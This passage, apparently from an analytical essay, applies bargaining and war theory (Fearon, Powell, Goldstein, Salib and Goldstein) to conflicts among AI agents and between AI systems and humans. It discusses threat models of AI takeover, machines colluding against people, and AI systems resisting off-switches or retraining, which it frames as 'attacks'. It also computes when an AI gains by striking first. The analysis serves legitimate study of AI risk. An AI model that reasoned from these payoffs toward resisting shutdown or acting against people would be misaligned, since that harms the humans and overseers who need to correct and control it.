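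The choice of model also mattered more in some simulations than in others. Every world in the town simulation had the same rules and starting resources, yet outcomes ranged from perfect order to extinction. In Rehm's fishery, scarcity mattered more than most other differences. The same eight models, with the same power to make laws, fell from 75% success to 2.5% under scarcity. Observing that a model keeps order when resources are plentiful may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will behave when they run short.

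Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no valid society of AI agents exists yet. One of their requirements is that each agent pursue its own objective even when it conflicts with the group's, and they find that many simulations lack such agents. The criticism applies to the town, whose residents were told to do what was best for themselves, the community, the city and the universe. Lee and colleagues also require shared rules and governance, which would exclude an anarchy by definition. That seems too strict, because Hirshleifer's gold miners and elephant seals had regular dealings worth explaining with no one governing them.

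Clearer objectives would make the agents easier to interpret, but not necessarily more peaceful. More capable models should waste less through idleness, missed messages and crowded roads. But in the lake simulation, a selfish agent that calculates correctly still gains by taking the extra ton.

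## Shifts in power and the position of humans

The agents in the simulated towns and fisheries ran the same models throughout. At a real shared pool, one company could later install a much stronger model, and its rival might well hear about it in advance. A peace that suits both companies' agents now would have to last through that change.

### Can a truce grow into trust?

Rawls doubted that an arrangement based only on the parties' interests would last, because he thought it depended on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies", such as two rivals happening to be equally strong.

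Rawls also described how a truce might lose this weakness over time. As Basu recounts, he thought that people could at first accept a democratic constitution only as an alternative to civil war, and later come to support it on principle. Institutions that work well for a long time encourage compromise, and people tend to trust others who visibly intend to do their part.

Machines could form habits of cooperation only if experience changed them. An agent that is reset each day cannot form habits, and a company that replaces its model loses any habits the old one had. Restraint matters most in the strong new model, which has never dealt with the rival. Its developer could train it on the record of past cooperation, but the rival would have to trust the developer to do so.

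Basu disputes the objection, arguing that selfish citizens can keep a constitution going through changes of government because they expected such changes when they agreed to it. A leader who refuses to leave office needs many helpers, and citizens who want others to defend their rights later have reason to withhold that help. But the argument depends on how a constitution differs from a treaty. A constitution creates a government and regulates who holds power, whereas states gain and lose power outside the terms of their treaties. The two agents at the pool have only a treaty. In a society of a thousand agents, an agent that became somewhat stronger would still need helpers, so Basu's argument has some force there, as long as the others can coordinate.

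### Why a deal normally beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) worked out more exactly when a change in power leads to war. He starts from the same point as Skaperdas, that a deal saves what a fight would destroy. If two sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of taking everything, each would gain $30 on average by fighting. Both do better with any split that gives each more than that.

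More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, the first side wins a war with probability *p*, and the two sides lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ by fighting, whoever wins. Both prefer peace if the first side's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. If *p* rises, they can adjust the split to match, so a change in power is not by itself a reason to fight.

This result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thought the second assumption was rarely a problem, because sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even when the sides cannot divide the prize, there are agreements that both would prefer to war, but they lack a way to make sure that both keep to such an agreement.

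Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, and each has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength. Or they may agree about everything but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### A rival that is getting stronger

Suppose two agents have one unit of processor time to divide tonight and another tomorrow. The winner of a war tonight takes both units, and each side loses *c* in a war on either night. One agent would win a war tonight with probability 0.3, but after an upgrade it would win one tomorrow with probability 0.8.

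| The declining agent's choice | From tonight's unit | From tomorrow's unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight tonight | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 − *c* |
| Wait, on the best possible terms | 1 | 0.2 − *c* | 1.2 − *c* |

The rival can offer the declining agent at most the entire unit tonight. Tomorrow, the agent would expect only 0.2 − *c* from fighting, so the rival can leave it with just that much. Accepting the offer therefore gives the agent at most 1.2 − *c* in total, which is 0.2 less than it would expect from fighting tonight.

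The war leaves both agents worse off than a deal would. If *c* is 0.1, the declining agent gets 1.3 from war and the rival gets 0.5, while splitting the pool 70–30 on both nights would give them 1.4 and 0.6. The rival would promise this split tonight, but tomorrow it could demand 0.9, and the declining agent would have to accept. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for everyone fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

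Slightly increasing the losses from war does not prevent it, because *c* reduces the totals for fighting tonight and for waiting equally. Once *c* is above 0.2, the declining agent would rather get nothing tomorrow than fight, so waiting is worth 1. Fighting tonight stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 0.4.

A smaller shift makes peace possible. If the rival's chance of winning rises only to 0.5, waiting can be worth up to 1.5 − *c* to the other side, which is more than the 1.4 − *c* it would get from fighting now. The rival has to give up at least 0.9 of tonight's unit to make waiting as good as fighting for the other side. If it gives up exactly 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the rival still ends up with 0.7, compared with 0.5 from a war.

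Fearon also analysed dealings with no last round. If the two sides have a discount factor of δ and the rival's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the declining side attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Unless war causes large losses, the right-hand side is close to zero, and peace requires the rival's chance of winning to grow by a factor of at most about 1/δ per round. When δ is 0.9, the chance can grow by about 11% per round, so the climb from 0.3 to 0.8 must take at least 10 rounds. When δ is 0.99, it must take at least 98. Patience helps agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient agent cares more about the bad terms it will get later.

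The rising side can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to make matching gains. Similarly, an agent awaiting an upgrade could hand some processors to its rival, or its company could let the rival use the same new model.

### First strikes and the cost of standing guard

Fearon compares some dangerous situations to a meeting of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. In general, no peace is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if each agent wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 30% when it strikes second, the gain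 is 0.4, and costs of 0.1 each, or 0.2 combined, are too low to keep the peace.

Powell showed that such first strikes have the same cause as attacks on a rising rival. In both cases, power would shift quickly and by a large amount if one side held back. The same is true of disputes over sources of power, such as high ground or, at the pool, the processors that run attack programs.

Powell also identified a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Suppose two agents each hold 50 hours a night and spend 15 of them on guard duty, which leaves 35 for work. A war would give each an even chance of holding all 100 hours with nobody left to guard against, for an average of 50 hours of work. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 15 hours a night are worth 150 hours today, so both would rather fight if each would lose less than that in the fighting itself.

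### Hidden strength, fast growth and weak promises

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a conflict between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. He argues that all the usual causes of war would be stronger than in a conflict between states. Much of his argument also applies to a conflict between two machines.

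One cause of conflict is that nobody would know who was likely to win. People cannot work out the chance of victory from a score on a multiple-choice test, there have been no earlier wars to learn from, and developers cannot read a trained network's plans. People may also be overconfident if they assume that AI systems will always be docile tools. In the example with $100, if both sides think they have a 75% chance of winning, each wants at least $55, so no split satisfies both.

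Talking may not correct such mistakes. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. According to Fearon, Japan could not persuade Russia with claims about its army, and revealing its war plan might have ruined the plan. An agent that has found a flaw in its rival's defences is in the same position, because proving the flaw exists would let the rival repair it.

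Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, which would help when both sides are overconfident but not when the problem is commitment. Powell points out that Britain moved closer to war in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims. In the two-night example, the agents know each other's strength exactly, and the declining agent attacks because it knows when the upgrade will arrive.

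Goldstein's second cause is fast growth. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because they leave no time to adjust the terms gradually. The problem is worse with software because a company can replace its agent overnight. Goldstein proposes limits on how fast capabilities grow, but in an anarchy a rising side would also gain by breaking a promise to respect those limits.

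Some of the most important deals would themselves shift power. If an AI system accepts an off-switch, it is weaker in every later negotiation, and it cannot trust people not to use the switch to press new demands. If people grant the system even a limited right to improve itself, it becomes stronger, and they cannot trust it to stop at the agreed level.

Unlike a state, a machine agent can commit itself by showing its rival a program that caps what it will ever demand. This could solve the two-night problem only if the cap bound tomorrow's upgraded agent as well as tonight's, but a company that can install a new program can also remove the cap.

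Goldstein also explains why a war between people and machines might be hard to limit. Enemies often spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or farms, and their data centres may be in human cities. He suggests creating matching targets, for example by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster, or by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Two machines would probably find it easier to limit a war with each other, because each has data centres that the other can threaten.

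### When one side can win outright

Goldstein restricts his argument to AI systems that are not vastly stronger than people, because bargaining models do not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". The danger begins before a rival becomes that strong. If the declining agent knows that its rival is certain to win tomorrow, it can expect nothing tomorrow and at most 1 tonight. If a war would reduce its payoff by 0.1, it should attack tonight when its chance of winning is above 55%. If the dealings would otherwise continue indefinitely and δ is 0.9, any chance above 11% is enough.

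The belief that someone is about to win can therefore start a war even if the belief is false. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, makes this point about nuclear-armed countries, which would have reason to strike first at anyone they expected to take over the world with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Whoever is ahead could try to avoid attack by hiding their progress, but rivals who knew this might assume that any laboratory that stopped reporting progress was about to win.

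A coalition can end the balance of power faster than a single agent can, because joining forces requires no new invention. Five equally strong agents might balance one another for years until three of them agreed to rob the other two. Agents that can read each other's programs could form such an alliance within seconds, and fifty copies of the same model might act as an alliance from the start.

Foresight Institute proposes to prevent this by keeping power divided among many specialised systems that check one another. It also calls for computer security that holds however intelligent the attacker is. In Hirshleifer's terms, such security would make fighting less decisive, so that a more intelligent agent could get rich without being able to seize everything. But *Welcome New Players* concedes that the expectation of voluntary dealing could collapse if one participant grew nearly as large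 as the rest of the world combined. Keeping participants small is difficult if large ones are more efficient and nobody has the authority to break them up.

### Would the peace cover people?

A modus vivendi protects those who can make the others worse off by leaving it. Today that includes people, who own the processors, make the chips, run the power stations and can switch the agents off. If machines took over these roles, people would have less to offer or threaten them with, and the machines could keep a stable peace that doesn't protect people, just as colluding sellers can keep an agreement that doesn't protect buyers.

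The other supports for peace protect people less well than they protect machines. People cannot show their source code, so they cannot join agreements that depend on reading it. They are also too slow to retaliate in a contest that lasts seconds. Possession protects only holders who can fight back. In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, attacking a holder is worthwhile once the attacker's chance of winning is above 71%, which a machine might easily have against a person. Foresight Institute itself warns that AI agents might "out-cooperate" humans, because they can make commitments that people cannot.

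### Rights to own and to trade

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law could give AI systems a reason to keep the peace with people. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out their model. People and an AI system each choose whether to attack or to leave the other alone. For people, attacking means switching the system off or retraining it to have different goals. The payoffs are 1,000 times those in the prisoner's dilemma at the pool, so both attack.

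Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts. A system that cannot own anything cannot be paid, and without enforceable contracts it could not count on payment, so taking what it wants may be its best option. If it has these rights, it can earn resources by working for people, and it would lose that income by attacking them. The argument does not depend on the system sharing human values or being conscious.

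The forum post adds versions in which the two sides already depend on each other. In each version, a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets 0.

| Economic ties | Peace, each side | AI attacks peaceful people | People attack a peaceful AI | Both attack, each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Deep | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

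With moderate economic ties, people would prefer peace, but the AI system still gains by attacking, whatever people do. People can foresee this, so both attack. With deep ties, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. The AI system should then keep the peace if it thinks the chance that people will do the same is above one third. For people, the threshold is one fifth. The payoffs are invented, so they mainly show that some trade may not be enough to keep the peace.

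One objection is that property is a source of power. A system that can save its wages can buy processors, so granting it property rights may cause the shift in power that people fear. Goldstein's reply draws on research about rising states, which may have less reason to demand new terms when they already profit from trade. Trade also increases the losses from war. In the two-night example, the declining side no longer attacks if its losses from war would exceed 0.4.

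But the outcome depends on which side a war would harm. If a war would do 0.5 of damage to the declining side, that side keeps the peace tonight, even though it will get nothing tomorrow. People who came to depend on machines for food and medicine could be in that position. They would be better protected if machines depended on them and they could bargain with that dependence. If the declining side could set tomorrow's terms, it could keep 0.2 plus the amount of damage a war would do to its rival.

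Another objection is that contracts and property need courts, and courts need force behind them. People have less need of this protection while they are strong enough to enforce the law against machines, and the law may no longer bind machines once people lose that strength. The best reply is that machines might keep the courts going for their own benefit. A system with thousands of contracts with other machines would lose a lot if nobody enforced them, so it would have a reason to support some courts, though not necessarily courts that hear claims brought by humans.

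Goldstein also suggests making AI systems citizens of democratic states. This would replace the treaty with the kind of constitution that Basu defends, in which power can change hands under agreed rules. Elections would need new rules, since an AI citizen could gain extra votes by copying itself.

### If people have nothing to sell

*Gaming the Future* makes a broader case for voluntary cooperation. Its premise is that nobody has to check what an AI system ultimately wants if the system can get resources only by offering something that others accept. Foresight Institute cites the US Constitution as a precedent, because its framers set institutions against one another instead of relying on any of them to have good aims.

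*Welcome New Players* uses the principle of comparative advantage to answer the worry that machines will eventually do everything better than people. Under this principle, even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading. Suppose an agent can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or make 2 repairs. The agent gives up 2 reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. If they exchange one report for one repair, the person can spend an hour on repairs and get 2 reports instead of writing 1. The agent gets 2 repairs for 2 reports instead of giving up 4 to make them itself.

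The person and the agent both gain, but the agent could have made those repairs in 2.4 minutes. If the agent needs longer than that to find the person, explain the job and check the work, no wage makes the trade worthwhile. Even if those steps took no time, an hour of human work would buy at most 2.4 minutes of the agent's time, which may not be enough to live on.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, and an agent in an anarchy can steal instead. If a person's land is worth more to the agent as a data centre site than the person's work, the agent gains by taking the land unless someone stops it. Foresight Institute accepts that everything depends on preventing this. It blames people's atrocities against animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and argues that people can still set one up with the machines they build.

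People who can no longer sell their work might still live on rent from land, processors or shares, if machines respected their ownership. Foresight Institute argues that a participant that is small compared with the rest has an interest in upholding the rules for everyone. But the rules could protect only machines. Limits hold best when everybody can recognise them, and the line between people and machines is very easy to recognise, so agents could agree to take from people without starting to rob one another.

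The best reply is that machines become obsolete too. An agent that expects a much stronger model to replace it within a year has reason to want a rule that protects owners who can no longer compete or defend themselves. If machines take everything from people for being weak and no longer useful, they set a precedent that their successors can use against them. This gives an agent a selfish reason to respect human property, but only if it cares about what happens after it is replaced and expects its successor to follow precedent.
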